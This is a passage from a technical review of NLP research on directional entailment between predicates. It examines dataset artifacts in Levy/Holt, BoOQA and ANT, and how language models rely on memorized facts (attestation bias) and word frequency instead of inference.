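| BERT-large | 10.8% | 20.2% | 54.9% | 37.4% |

RoBERTa-base gained 7 points from direction in one comparison and 10 in the other. The team calls these gains modest and takes them as a sign that RoBERTa has limited ability to detect direction. BERT-large gained 17.5 points from direction in one comparison and lost 9.4 in the other, which the team attributes to unstable training on small datasets. Because BERT-large's results vary so widely, it's hard to conclude much from RoBERTa-base's smaller gains.

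The test also has a weakness, which is that it can be solved without directional knowledge. The paper's appendix describes an ideal symmetric measure that gives 1 to paraphrases, 0.5 to one-way pairs in either order, and 0 to unrelated pairs. This measure would score 100% on both of these comparisons without any information about order. A small gain from ordinary prompts therefore doesn't show that a model lacks directional knowledge. The low scores do show that the models were bad at telling a true paraphrase from a near-paraphrase.

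### The score without the premise

For the hypothesis-only baseline, the team used the same method but replaced every premise with the word "true", which produced inputs such as "true, which means that John went to IKEA".

Li and colleagues report the 48.9% for the directional subset directly. For the other comparisons, they give the ratio of the full model's score to the hypothesis-only score, and the approximate figures below are calculated from those ratios.

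| Groups to tell apart | Full model | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| One-way entailments / reversed pairs | 82.9% | 48.9% |
| Paraphrases / reversed pairs | 45.8% | about 30% |
| Reversed pairs / unrelated pairs | 58.6% | about 28% |
| Paraphrases / unrelated pairs | 79.1% | about 26% |
| Paraphrases / one-way entailments | 26.9% | about 9% |

The ratio for the remaining comparison, between one-way entailments and unrelated pairs, is also about three.

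The hypotheses in the directional subset reveal more about the label than those of any other combination, even though nobody wrote them to fit a label. The model trained on the full dataset and given both sentences scored 46.4% on the subset, slightly lower than this model scored without the premise.

The team warns against subtracting 48.9 from 82.9 to work out how much of the score comes from inference, because normalized AUC values can be compared but not added or subtracted.

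### Why pairing makes the hypothesis informative

The paper doesn't identify which features of the hypotheses revealed the labels. The explanation here is inferred from how Holt built the subset.

Take one of the pairs that Holt's workers judged, with "silver" and "medicine" as invented arguments. It produces two items:

1. Premise "Silver is widely used in medicine", hypothesis "Silver is used in medicine": entailed.
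2. Premise "Silver is used in medicine", hypothesis "Silver is widely used in medicine": not entailed.

As in the geyser pair, the true item has the general predicate ("used in") in its hypothesis, and the false item has the specific one ("widely used in"). This holds for every pair in the subset, because a one-way entailment by definition runs from the specific predicate to the general one. A model that can guess whether a hypothesis is the general or the specific sentence of its pair can therefore guess the label without seeing the premise.

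Write G(w) for the number of pairs in which predicate w is the general half, and S(w) for the number in which it is the specific half. Among the items that have w in the hypothesis,

share entailed = G(w) / (G(w) + S(w))

As an invented example, suppose "used in" is the general half of eight pairs and the specific half of two, while "widely used in" is the general half of one and the specific half of nine. A hypothesis with "used in" is then entailed 80% of the time, and one with "widely used in" 10% of the time. A model that always answers "entailed" to the first and "not entailed" to the second gets 17 of the 20 items right.

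A model has many chances to learn such tendencies from the subset, because its 1,207 pairs come from at most 573 questions and many predicates must recur. A model may also learn cues that carry over to new predicates. Words like "widely" usually make a statement more specific, so they should appear more often in false hypotheses. Word frequency is another possible cue, since general predicates tend to be more common in text.

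Paraphrases and unrelated pairs don't produce this cue because reversing them leaves the label unchanged. That fits the much lower hypothesis-only score on the symmetric subset.

Better selection of pairs could weaken the cue but not remove it. In the chain from "sprinted to" to "ran to" to "went to", "ran to" is the general half of one pair and the specific half of the other, so it doesn't help a hypothesis-only model predict the label. But "sprinted to" is always specific and "went to" is always general, so the model can still get three of the four items right. Any set of one-way entailments with consistent labels has such end points, because a chain that returned to its starting point would make all its predicates equivalent.

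The premise contains the same cue in reverse, since the premise of a true item always has the more specific predicate. A model that reads both sentences could score well above 48.9% by estimating how general each predicate is and answering "entailed" whenever the hypothesis is more general. This rule would be perfect on the directional subset, where the two predicates are always related, but nearly useless for telling paraphrases from unrelated pairs, a task on which the model trained on the directional subset scored 9.9%.

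Knowing which of two predicates is more general is part of knowing the direction of an entailment, so a model that used this rule would be using some relevant knowledge. But it would also accept "John fell ill in IKEA, which means that John went to some trouble in IKEA" as readily as a real entailment. The subset has no unrelated pairs, so it can't reveal this kind of error.

### BoOQA: questions about the news

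Li and colleagues wanted a test that didn't share these cues with any training set, so they built BoOQA (Boolean Open QA) automatically from news articles. A system has to use other statements in the news to judge whether a given statement is true.

The English version uses 7.8 million articles from 2007 to 2017, and the Chinese version uses 2.4 million from 2016. A program groups the articles into three-day periods and looks for pairs of names or things that at least 15 articles mention together, with at least 15 different predicates. Statements about these pairs become the true items.

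To make a false item, the program replaces part of a true statement with a more specific term from WordNet. "John goes to IKEA" might become "John drives to IKEA". The program keeps the new statement only if it passes two checks:

1. The new predicate occurs with at least 30 different pairs of arguments somewhere in the articles. This removes odd phrases such as "foul game with", which the program might produce from "play game with".
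2. Neither the new predicate nor any of its WordNet synonyms occurs with these arguments during the same three days.

The second check assumes that the press reports all the known facts and nothing else. A person can drive to IKEA without any newspaper mentioning the car, so some "false" statements may be true. The 15-article requirement reduces this risk by limiting the dataset to heavily reported events.

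The English test set has 21,773 true statements and 36,755 false ones. The team checked 100 of each and found that 86 of the true statements and 87 of the false ones made sense, while others, such as "Police recites suspect", did not.

To answer an item, a system collects the other statements about the same two arguments from the same three days, leaving out the sentence the item came from. It scores each statement as a premise for the item and keeps the highest score. Direction matters because a false statement often entails something the articles do report. If they report that John visited IKEA, a symmetric measure assigns some score to "John drove to IKEA" because the meanings are close, even though visiting IKEA doesn't entail driving there. The team worked through eight combinations of entailments between a true statement, a false one and the evidence. A perfect directional measure beat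 a perfect symmetric one in four of them and tied in the rest.

| System | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BERT similarity, no training on entailment | 15.9% | 30.6% |
| RoBERTa trained on full Levy/Holt | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Same, with symmetric prompts | 26.2% | not tested |
| RoBERTa trained on the symmetric subset | 25.1% | not tested |
| RoBERTa trained on the directional subset | 15.1% | not tested |
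| Entailment graph: BInc | 29.8% | 39.5% |
| Entailment graph: CNCE | 34.5% | not tested |
| Entailment graph: EGT2 | 26.8% | not tested |

RoBERTa scored about the same on the English BoOQA test whether or not its training included directional examples, and whether or not its prompts could express direction. This is the team's best evidence that the model learned nothing useful about direction from Levy/Holt. On BoOQA, unlike in the comparisons with paraphrases, a perfect symmetric measure would score lower than a directional one.

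The model trained on the directional subset alone did worse than plain BERT similarity. Li and colleagues conclude that dataset artifacts had corrupted its judgments. But either the small training set, only 502 items, or its lack of unrelated pairs could also explain the low score. Much of what a system retrieves from three days of news is unrelated to the statement in question, and the model had not trained on any such pairs.

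The best entailment graph, CNCE, reached 34.5% without any labeled entailments. Its advantage was greatest among the answers it scored highest, where direction should matter most. But its precision soon fell below 60% as recall increased, because the graph is missing many predicates or links.

The lead of the graphs doesn't show that language models can't learn direction. CNCE itself uses a language model, which it trains on millions of examples from text. The graphs were also learned largely from news, like BoOQA, while Levy/Holt's sentences come from books. (The team removed from BoOQA any article used to build a graph.)

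The EGT2 graph did best of the four that the team tested on the directional subset but worst of the three tested on English BoOQA. EGT2 relies on a language model trained on MultiNLI, and the team speculates that it may have learned annotators' habits from that dataset that also help on Levy/Holt. The team also suggests that the directional test set may be too small to rank systems reliably.

### BoOQA has cues in its hypotheses too

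The team ran the hypothesis-only check on BoOQA, this time training on part of BoOQA. They replaced the names with types such as "person" so that the model couldn't use memorized facts about whether the events had happened. The model scored 51.0% in English and 84.2% in Chinese.

The English figure is slightly higher than the 48.9% for the directional subset and well above the 34.5% of the best entailment graph, which has access to the news text. It is still an improvement on the 78.3% that the same check gave on an earlier English dataset of the same design. For BoOQA, the team chose false statements whose predicates were about as common as those of the true ones. They accept that clues remain, since it is hard to make a program's substitutions resemble statements written by journalists.

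The team defends BoOQA by saying that nobody should train on it. A cue helps a model only if the model learned it in training, and hypothesis-only models trained on Levy/Holt scored 0.8% to 2.8% on English BoOQA and 1.2% to 4.0% on Chinese. The team asks anyone who trains on other data to run the same hypothesis-only test.

This defence is reasonable for the models in the paper, but weaker for a large language model that has already learned which statements are plausible. Such a model might rate "Police recites suspect" as unlikely without any training on BoOQA, and it might have memorized news from 2007 to 2017.

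BoOQA's false statements are more specific than the true ones they come from, so a model that had learned to label general hypotheses as entailed should do well on them. But the hypothesis-only model trained on the directional subset scored 1.1% on BoOQA. It may have learned which phrases tend to be entailed in Levy/Holt, such as "found in", rather than a broad preference for general predicates. Matching the predicates' frequencies may also have removed any broad preference that would have helped.

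### How much the paper settles about direction

An October 2022 version of the paper states that the Levy/Holt experiments "cannot conclusively prove or falsify" claims about direction in trained language models. The version published in December drops that sentence but still calls the experiments "tedious and inconclusive" and presents BoOQA as the way to reach a final conclusion. It also replaces "verify" with "prove" in the introduction's claim that language models have limited ability to learn directional entailment.

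The earlier wording fits the evidence better. When a model fails to learn a task from a few hundred examples, it may lack the necessary knowledge, or the examples may have been too few or too easy to solve in another way. The BoOQA results also suggest that training on Levy/Holt didn't help RoBERTa with direction elsewhere. Both versions state that the team lacked the resources to test models as large as GPT-3, so the "language models" in the title are BERT and RoBERTa.

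The evidence against the benchmark is stronger than the evidence against the models. When a model has been trained on the directional subset, a high score on that subset is poor evidence that it can judge direction. The hypothesis-only result doesn't directly undermine the scores of systems that never trained on Levy/Holt's labels, such as most entailment graphs, because they had no chance to learn the dataset's particular phrases.

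*Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models*, co-authored by Li, tested the trained RoBERTa on a harder version of BoOQA that includes people and places with little news coverage. RoBERTa scored 17.0% and an entailment graph scored 21.3%. With at least 15 pieces of evidence per question, RoBERTa scored 26.1% and the graph 36.6%, so more evidence helped the graph more.

### ANT: a directional dataset made by experts

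In 2023, Liane Guillou and Sander Bijl de Vroe released ANT, another dataset for entailment between predicates. Experts grouped predicates into clusters of paraphrases and judged which clusters entail which. A program then used WordNet and other dictionaries to expand these judgments into thousands of questions. As in Levy/Holt, the directional subset includes each pair in both orders. It has 2,930 questions, and half are entailments.

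For example, "The audience applauded the comedian" entails "The audience observed the comedian", and "The laptop satisfied the criteria" entails "The laptop was assessed against the criteria". Neither entailment holds in reverse. The audience and the laptop are unnamed, so a model has no stored facts about them to recall.

*Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* calls ANT a high-quality improvement on Levy/Holt and uses both to test a way of handling predicates missing from entailment graphs. When the premise's predicate is missing, the method uses RoBERTa to find similar predicates that are in the graph, such as "beat" for "obliterated". This raised the best graph's normalized AUC from 15.4% to 25.9% on ANT and from 9.4% to 13.5% on the directional subset of Levy/Holt. Doing the same for the hypothesis lowered both scores. The substitutes tend to be more general than the original,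 which is safe for a premise because whatever follows from "beat" also follows from "obliterated", but not for a hypothesis, because evidence that one team beat another doesn't show that it obliterated them.

The paper reports no hypothesis-only score for ANT, but the reasoning about pairs applies to it too. "Observed" is in the hypothesis of the true item about the comedian, and "applauded" is in the hypothesis of the false one. Expanding clusters could make the cue stronger. If a cluster of five specific predicates entails a cluster of four general ones, the program can make 20 pairs from one expert judgment, with each predicate always on the same side. A model trained on some of those pairs could label many of the others from the hypothesis alone. The entailment graphs in the paper didn't train on ANT's labels, so they couldn't have learned the cue from them.

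## 2023: Language models answer from memorized facts about named entities

Li's team trained RoBERTa on Levy/Holt's labels, so it could learn which phrases tend to be entailed. Large language models can be tested on the same dataset with a prompt and without that training, but their training text already includes a lot about New Zealand, Texas and YouTube. McKenna and colleagues tested how much this affects the models' answers. They use the term "attestation bias" for a model's tendency to answer "entailed" when it already treats the hypothesis as true, regardless of the premise.

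They tested three models on the directional subset: LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B (the numbers are billions of parameters) and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). A typical question was "If ephedrine is widely used in medicine, then ephedrine is used in medicine", with the choices entailment, neutral and contradiction. The team counted the last two as "not entailed". Four worked examples preceded each question, because the models did much worse on the development items without them. Two of the examples were the YouTube pair in both orders, with an explanation of each answer, so each prompt included a true hypothesis that didn't follow from its premise.

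### Asking a model what it believes

Nobody outside the companies can search all the text these models trained on, so McKenna and colleagues showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, unknown or false. The examples in this prompt were "Google bought YouTube" (true), "Yoshua Bengio likes oak trees" (unknown) and "The sun rises from the west" (false). If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as attested.

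This resembles the hypothesis-only baselines of 2018, except that those models had learned from labeled hypotheses, while here the model relies only on its memory. A "true" answer doesn't prove that the sentence was in the training text, since a model might guess that ephedrine is used in medicine because the name sounds like a drug. Whether it remembers or guesses, the model has judged the hypothesis without the premise.

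A model that ignores the premise and judges only whether the hypothesis is attested can still answer correctly. "Geysers are found in New Zealand" is attested and "Geysers are common to New Zealand" is not, so the model gets both orders of that pair right. Both sentences in the YouTube pair are attested, so it gets only one order right.

### A random premise

To separate memory from inference, McKenna and colleagues replaced each premise's predicate with a random one that takes the same types of arguments. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but its replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. The hypothesis is as believable as before, but the correct answer is now "not entailed" for nearly every item.

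| GPT-3.5's "entailed" answers | Hypothesis attested | Hypothesis not attested |
|---|---|---|
| Original premise | 77.6% | 63.6% |
| Random premise | 41.3% | 18.8% |

With a random premise, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to answer "entailed" if the hypothesis was attested, LLaMA 1.9 times and PaLM 2.0 times. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, not trained to follow instructions, so McKenna and colleagues trace the bias to pretraining.

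Telling GPT-3.5 to "ignore the veracity of these statements" hardly helped. Its rates of answering "entailed" fell slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%, but the ratio between them stayed at 2.2, so the model's own judgments of what was true influenced its answers as much as before.

This test is imperfect because some random premises do entail the hypothesis. The team checked them by hand and found that 9.6% did and another 3.8% were undecided, so some of the "false" answers were right. If these accidental entailments were spread evenly, removing them would increase the ratio. They would weaken the result only if concentrated among the attested hypotheses. Such a concentration is plausible, because general statements are easier both to believe and to entail.

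The published figures allow a rough check of the worst case. GPT-3.5's precision and recall imply that it answered "entailed" on 74% of the original items. For 77.6% and 63.6% to average 74%, about 74% of the hypotheses must have been attested. If every accidental entailment had an attested hypothesis and GPT-3.5 accepted them all, its rate of false "entailed" answers for attested hypotheses would be about 33%, still well above 18.8%. Counting the undecided cases as entailments too would lower it to about 28%.

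A more serious problem is that attested and unattested hypotheses also differ in wording. If attested hypotheses tend to have broad predicates such as "found in", a model might accept them for that reason, without recalling any fact. Changing the premise can't rule this out, because the hypothesis stays the same. The team's other test keeps the predicates and changes the names.

### Replacing the names

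McKenna and colleagues made three new versions of each item, replacing the names with type labels or with other names of the same type, so that the correct answer stayed the same:

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | India exports rice |
| Type labels | location X exports tons of food Y | location X exports food Y |
| Rare names | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies |
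| Common names | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | Helsinki exports Granny Smith |

The rare names came from the bottom 5% by frequency in a large collection of news, and the common names came from the top 5%. Type labels almost completely prevented the models from recalling facts. With these labels, GPT-3.5 classified only two of the hypotheses as true.

| Version | LLaMA recall | LLaMA precision | GPT-3.5 recall | GPT-3.5 precision | PaLM recall | PaLM precision |
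|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 67.0% | 92.3% | 62.4% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| Type labels | 66.9% | 69.0% | 75.7% | 65.1% | 50.8% | 79.8% |
| Rare names | 63.8% | 64.0% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 58.7% | 69.5% |
| Common names | 53.7% | 67.2% | 55.3% | 68.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% |

GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names and only 55.3% with common ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the models use names as an index to look up stored facts. Common names lowered recall more than rare ones in all three models. The team attributes this to models getting worse at drawing new inferences about something the more text about it they were trained on. For example, a model may have been trained on enough text about Helsinki to reject the claim that it exports apples, but have little basis for rejecting any claim about Sloterdijk.

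The fall in recall overstates how much performance worsened. GPT-3.5 also accepted fewer false items, 25% with common names compared with 56% with the original names (both figures are calculated from its precision and recall). Its accuracy therefore fell only from 68% to 65%. LLaMA's fell from 67% to 64%, and PaLM's from 74% to 65%. The original names mainly made GPT-3.5 answer "entailed" more often, whether or not that was correct.

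The effect was smaller on RTE-1, whose sentences are longer and more varied. GPT-3.5's recall dropped from 96.5% to 80.5% with common names, but PaLM's dropped by only two points and LLaMA's by one.

#### Would harmless rewording do the same?

Language models sometimes change their answers after trivial edits, so a change after a name swap doesn't prove that the name caused it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the words. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant difference, and none of those involved gender.

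McKenna and colleagues had no such baseline. Replacing both names changes much of a short sentence, and Yang and colleagues found that answers tend to change more often as paraphrases alter more words.

General sensitivity alone doesn't easily explain two features of the 2023 results. Random changes would move a model's share of "entailed" answers towards 50%. They could explain why GPT-3.5's share fell from 74% to 51% with rare names, but not why it fell to 40% with common names. The rare-name and common-name edits are also about the same size, so each is a rough control for the other, yet common names harmed every model's performance more.

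This makes it likely that familiarity with the names mattered, though not necessarily through a stored fact. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. Models of up to 32 billion parameters tended to choose the more famous of the two, sometimes contradicting the figures they gave when asked about each one separately. Common names might affect entailment judgments in a similarly indirect way. A paraphrase baseline for Levy/Holt would help show how much of the drop is due to the names. It would need to keep India and rice and reword the rest without changing the entailment.

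### Consistent and adversarial items

McKenna and colleagues also divided the test items by whether attestation gives the right answer. An item is consistent if its hypothesis is both attested and entailed, or neither, and adversarial if its hypothesis is only one of the two. "Google bought YouTube" / "Google owns YouTube" is consistent. "Apple owns Samsung" / "Apple bought Samsung" is also consistent, because the hypothesis is neither attested nor entailed. Reversing either pair makes it adversarial.

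In 2024, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-70B, without worked examples. The scores below are normalized AUC, so 0% is chance level.

| Model | Original names: consistent | Original names: adversarial | Type labels: consistent | Type labels: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5% | 8.1% | 52.1% | 34.4% |
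| GPT-3.5 | 85.0% | 10.8% | 67.1% | 18.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1% | 31.5% | 58.1% | 46.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.1% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 2.4% |

GPT-3.5 appears to judge entailment very well on the consistent half of the benchmark but little better than chance on the adversarial half. GPT-4, a later model, also did worse on adversarial items. Its F1 score was 85.1% on consistent items and 67.6% on adversarial ones, compared with 70.3% and 62.0% for always answering "entailed".

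One possible objection is that each model reported its own beliefs. Both prompts listed the positive answer as choice A, so a model that tended to choose A for certain wordings would seem to believe a hypothesis and then act on that belief. To address problems of this kind, McKenna and colleagues re-divided the items by a majority vote of the three models. The gap between consistent and adversarial items grew slightly for LLaMA and PaLM but shrank from 74 points to 47 for GPT-3.5. They conclude that such quirks don't explain the results. It's fair to conclude that the gap exists, but GPT-3.5's own answers probably exaggerated its size. The vote also doesn't fully rule out a shared preference for choice A, because all three models saw the same format.

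If the models were looking up facts by name, replacing the names with type labels should close most of the gap. It did for LLaMA (57 points to 18) and PaLM (48 to 12). But GPT-3.5 still had a gap of 48 points, and the two models in the 2024 paper still had gaps of about 68.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the way the items were divided. Holt pairs true items with their false reverses, so a model gains nothing by giving both the same answer, but dividing the items by attestation puts the two halves of many pairs in different subsets. When a model labels both sentences true, as with YouTube, the true item is consistent and its false reverse is adversarial. When it labels neither true, the true item is adversarial and the false one is consistent. A model that answers yes whenever a pair's content is believable, regardless of order, will therefore score well on the consistent items and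 below chance on the adversarial ones. Some predicates may make a sentence sound believable even without names. The split scores show that the models' answers track the believability of the hypothesis, but not that memorized facts about named entities account for the whole difference.

### What the cue is worth overall

Memory probably doesn't account for most of a model's success, judging by the sizes of the consistent and adversarial groups, even though the scores on the two groups are far apart.

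| Model | Consistent items | Adversarial items | Accuracy from attestation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 955 | 829 | 53.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 947 | 837 | 53.1% |
| PaLM-540B | 999 | 785 | 56.0% |

A model that ignored the premises and answered only from its beliefs would get 53% to 56% of the items right, compared with 50% for guessing. Holt's pairing keeps the score this close to chance. Attestation can indicate a pair's direction only when the model believes one sentence and not the other, and even then it can be wrong. Across 892 pairs, attestation for GPT-3.5 indicated the right direction only 55 more times than the wrong one.

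When a model combines this cue with real inference, the net gain can be smaller still. Suppose that relying on attestation raises GPT-3.5's accuracy by 20 points on consistent items and lowers it by 20 points on adversarial ones. The effect on its total accuracy is then

20 × (947 − 837) / 1,784 ≈ 1.2 points

For PaLM, whose beliefs agree with the labels more often, it would be 2.4 points. The cue therefore affects which items a model gets right much more than how many it gets right.

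The 2024 results fit this well. Replacing names with type labels made almost no difference to either model's score on the whole directional subset. GPT-3.5-Turbo's normalized AUC was 23.9% with the original names and 25.9% with type labels, while Llama-3-70B's was 36.7% and 35.1%.

The results on the 2023 development items are less clear. Type labels raised LLaMA's normalized AUC from 30.0% to 34.6% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 49.2% to 39.8% and PaLM's from 60.9% to 48.1%. Either the names helped those two models more than the accuracy calculation suggests, or phrases like "location X" confused them. With only 630 items, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

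The bias can do harm even when its effect on the total is small. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a program that answers employees' questions from a company rulebook. If the rulebook doesn't cover a point, the program may answer from other text it was trained on and present the answer as company policy. Unlike in Levy/Holt, nothing ensures that lucky answers in one direction balance errors in the other.

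### Models of 2025 and 2026

The models in the 2023 study are long out of date. The newest attestation test on Levy/Holt appears to be in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, by Cheng, Li and colleagues (March 2025). They tested four open-weight models with random premises and subtracted the share of "entailed" answers for unattested hypotheses from the share for attested ones. They also replaced names, as in "Elon Musk was the Governor of Paris". The scores here are ordinary AUC, for which chance on the directional subset is 50%.

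| Model | Attestation gap, random premises | AUC, original | AUC, rare names | AUC, common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 points | 69.3% | 66.2% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 points | 69.8% | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 points | 66.9% | 61.8% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 points | 77.4% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

All four models had the bias, and common names again did more harm than rare ones. The paper's main purpose was to reduce the bias through further training.

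The same paper in effect includes an accidental control for name swaps. SNLI has few named entities, so the team had ChatGPT replace ordinary things, such as an apple with a book. The four models' AUC fell by 7 to 10 points, about as much as on Levy/Holt with common names (8 to 10 points). The team suspects that the models had memorized SNLI items. If so, the SNLI drop also comes from memory, but not memory of facts about named entities. If not, replacing almost anything in these sentences may lower a model's AUC by several points. The two datasets have different shares of true entailments, so the drops aren't strictly comparable, but they support the call for a paraphrase baseline.

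*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* used the same four models on Levy/Holt two months later to study word frequency. No one appears to have published an attestation test on Levy/Holt for any of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The evidence for those models comes from related tasks.

#### When a document contradicts a known fact

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave models a false sentence followed by a question about it. One sentence named David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. All five models in this test were more likely to keep their own answer when the fact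 was famous.

These models can clearly answer from a text that contradicts their memorized facts. But the sentence stated the answer outright, so the task required no inference. Attestation bias mostly concerns premises that don't settle whether the hypothesis is true, and a model that always follows clear statements might still answer from memorized facts in those cases.

#### Fictitious names in whole documents

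In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this. They took 100 introductions from Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. Then they made versions with the same structure but fictitious names, numbers and dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine models, answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real details and 92.3% with fictitious ones, so its error rate rose by a factor of 1.8. On reasoning questions whose answer changed with the details, all nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions.

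The team also checked whether wrong answers to the fictitious reasoning questions repeated the real-world fact. Only 1.0% to 3.2% did, and the team concludes that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that uses names to look up facts would rarely give the real-world answer once every name had been replaced. The model could still have relied on recall when the names were real, since recall and reasoning would usually lead to the same answer in that case.

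Some questions were about information that the document didn't contain, and the correct response was to say so. These questions are the nearest equivalent to an attested hypothesis that doesn't follow from its premise. If current models filled such gaps from memory, they should do better with fictitious names, because they would have nothing to recall. Tighidet and colleagues found few significant differences, and those went in both directions. Claude did slightly worse with fictitious names, but the difference wasn't significant. This suggests that the attestation bias found in 2023 is weak or absent in the best model they tested, at least when it answers questions about a document.

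#### Believable conclusions in formal logic

Researchers have also found a related bias in syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. A syllogism can be valid even if its conclusion is absurd. For example, if all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, then some dogs are cats (adapted from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, 2025). *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and found that most did better when the logically correct answer agreed with intuition. The organizers of a 2026 competition reduced a system's accuracy score according to how much the believability of the content affected its judgments, as *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains.

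## 2023–2025: Word frequency as a cue to the direction of entailment

Attestation helps a model little on the directional subset as a whole. Word frequency can help more, because general predicates tend to be more common than specific ones. McKenna and colleagues define relative-frequency bias as a model's tendency to answer "entailed" when the premise's predicate is rarer than the hypothesis's.

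One of their examples is that "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the other way around, because a drink can contain alcohol without being mostly alcohol. "Contains" is much more common than "consists chiefly of", so the frequency rule gets both orders right:

1. Premise "consists chiefly of", hypothesis "contains": the premise is rarer, so the rule answers "entailed".
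2. Premise "contains", hypothesis "consists chiefly of": the premise is more common, so the rule answers "not entailed".

Holt's pairing doesn't cancel this cue, because the frequency comparison reverses along with the label. A rule based on word frequency therefore gets both items of a pair right or both wrong.

### When the general word is rarer

The link between frequency and generality has exceptions. *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* explains them with 1970s research on nouns, which found that people mostly use words at a middle, "basic" level, such as "dog" and "table". More general and more specific words are both rarer. People rarely call a cat a mammal, for instance, so the entailment from "cat" to "mammal" runs from a common word to a rarer one. The paper assumes that predicates follow the same pattern, with "actuate" more general than the basic level and "defenestrate"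 more specific. Specific predicates far outnumber abstract ones, so the frequency rule should be right more often than wrong.

*More than just Frequency?* (Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde, 2021) measured how often the more general of two English nouns is also the more common one. This was true of 73% of 106,397 pairs from WordNet, and of 93% of another 3,366 pairs in which one word contained the other, as "lapdog" contains "dog". Many specific predicates in Levy/Holt likewise add words to a general one, as "widely used in" does to "used in". The added words make a phrase rarer, which probably makes frequency a better cue in this dataset than for single verbs. In *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset of word pairs rated by people, the figure is 78% for nouns and 64% for verbs, though it has only 121 verb pairs.

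### False "entailed" answers when the premise is rarer

To test whether language models use this cue, McKenna and colleagues estimated how common each predicate was in the models' training text. They used Google N-grams, which counts phrases in digitized books, and averaged the counts from 1950 to 2019. They left out names and reduced words to their dictionary forms. They treated the one-third of items whose two predicates were closest in frequency as ties and set them aside.

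McKenna and colleagues then repeated the random-premise test with type labels instead of names, so that the models had few facts to recall. LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailed" when the premise was the rarer sentence as when it was the more common one. The ratio was 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. With the original names, the models gave more false "entailed" answers overall, but frequency made less difference. The researchers suggest that models rely on memorized facts when they can and rely more on the predicates when they can't.

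The experiment doesn't show that the models compare the frequencies of the premise and the hypothesis. The premise is more likely to be the rarer sentence when the hypothesis is very common, so a model that favors common hypotheses would produce the same result, as would one that favors general hypotheses regardless of frequency. As in the attestation test, some of these answers were probably right, since a random premise is more likely to entail a general hypothesis by chance than a specific one.

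### How far frequency alone would get

McKenna and colleagues report how many items the frequency rule gets right and wrong, so we can calculate how well the rule would do by itself. In the last column, ties are treated as coin flips.

| Dataset | Right | Wrong | Tied | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy/Holt, directional subset | 972 | 220 | 592 | 82% | 71% |
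| RTE-1 | 286 | 247 | 267 | 54% | 52% |

For the directional subset, the last figure is

(972 + 592/2) / 1,784 = 71%

This is better than LLaMA (67%), GPT-3.5 (68%) and Holt's best method (67.9%), though not PaLM (74%). Frequency is nearly useless on RTE-1, where its 54% could be due to chance. RTE-1's items were not selected for one-way entailment between predicates, so many hypotheses are not simply more general versions of their premises.

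One of the measures Holt tested turns out to be close to a frequency rule itself. Cover's numerator, the number of name pairs that the two predicates share, is the same in both directions, so as long as it isn't zero,

Cover(p, q) > Cover(q, p) exactly when |T(p)| < |T(q)|

In this unweighted form, Cover always predicts that the predicate with fewer name pairs entails the one with more. Its 65.5% score on the directional subset may therefore reflect little more than how widely each predicate is used. Similarly, when Bott and colleagues tested four methods on nouns, three of them, including a weighted version of Cover, made nearly the same choices as a simple frequency comparison.

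The frequency cue can also inflate a model's total score much more than attestation can. With the same assumed 20-point effect on each group that gave attestation a gain of about 1.2 points for GPT-3.5, the gain from frequency is

20 × (972 − 220) / 1,784 ≈ 8.4 points

The actual effect was probably smaller, judging by the models' scores on the two groups. These are normalized AUC:

| Model | Original names: consistent | Original names: adversarial | Type labels: consistent | Type labels: adversarial |
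|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 42.1% | 32.3% | 55.3% | 34.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.5% | 43.2% | 50.4% | 35.0% |
| PaLM-540B | 63.3% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 47.3% |

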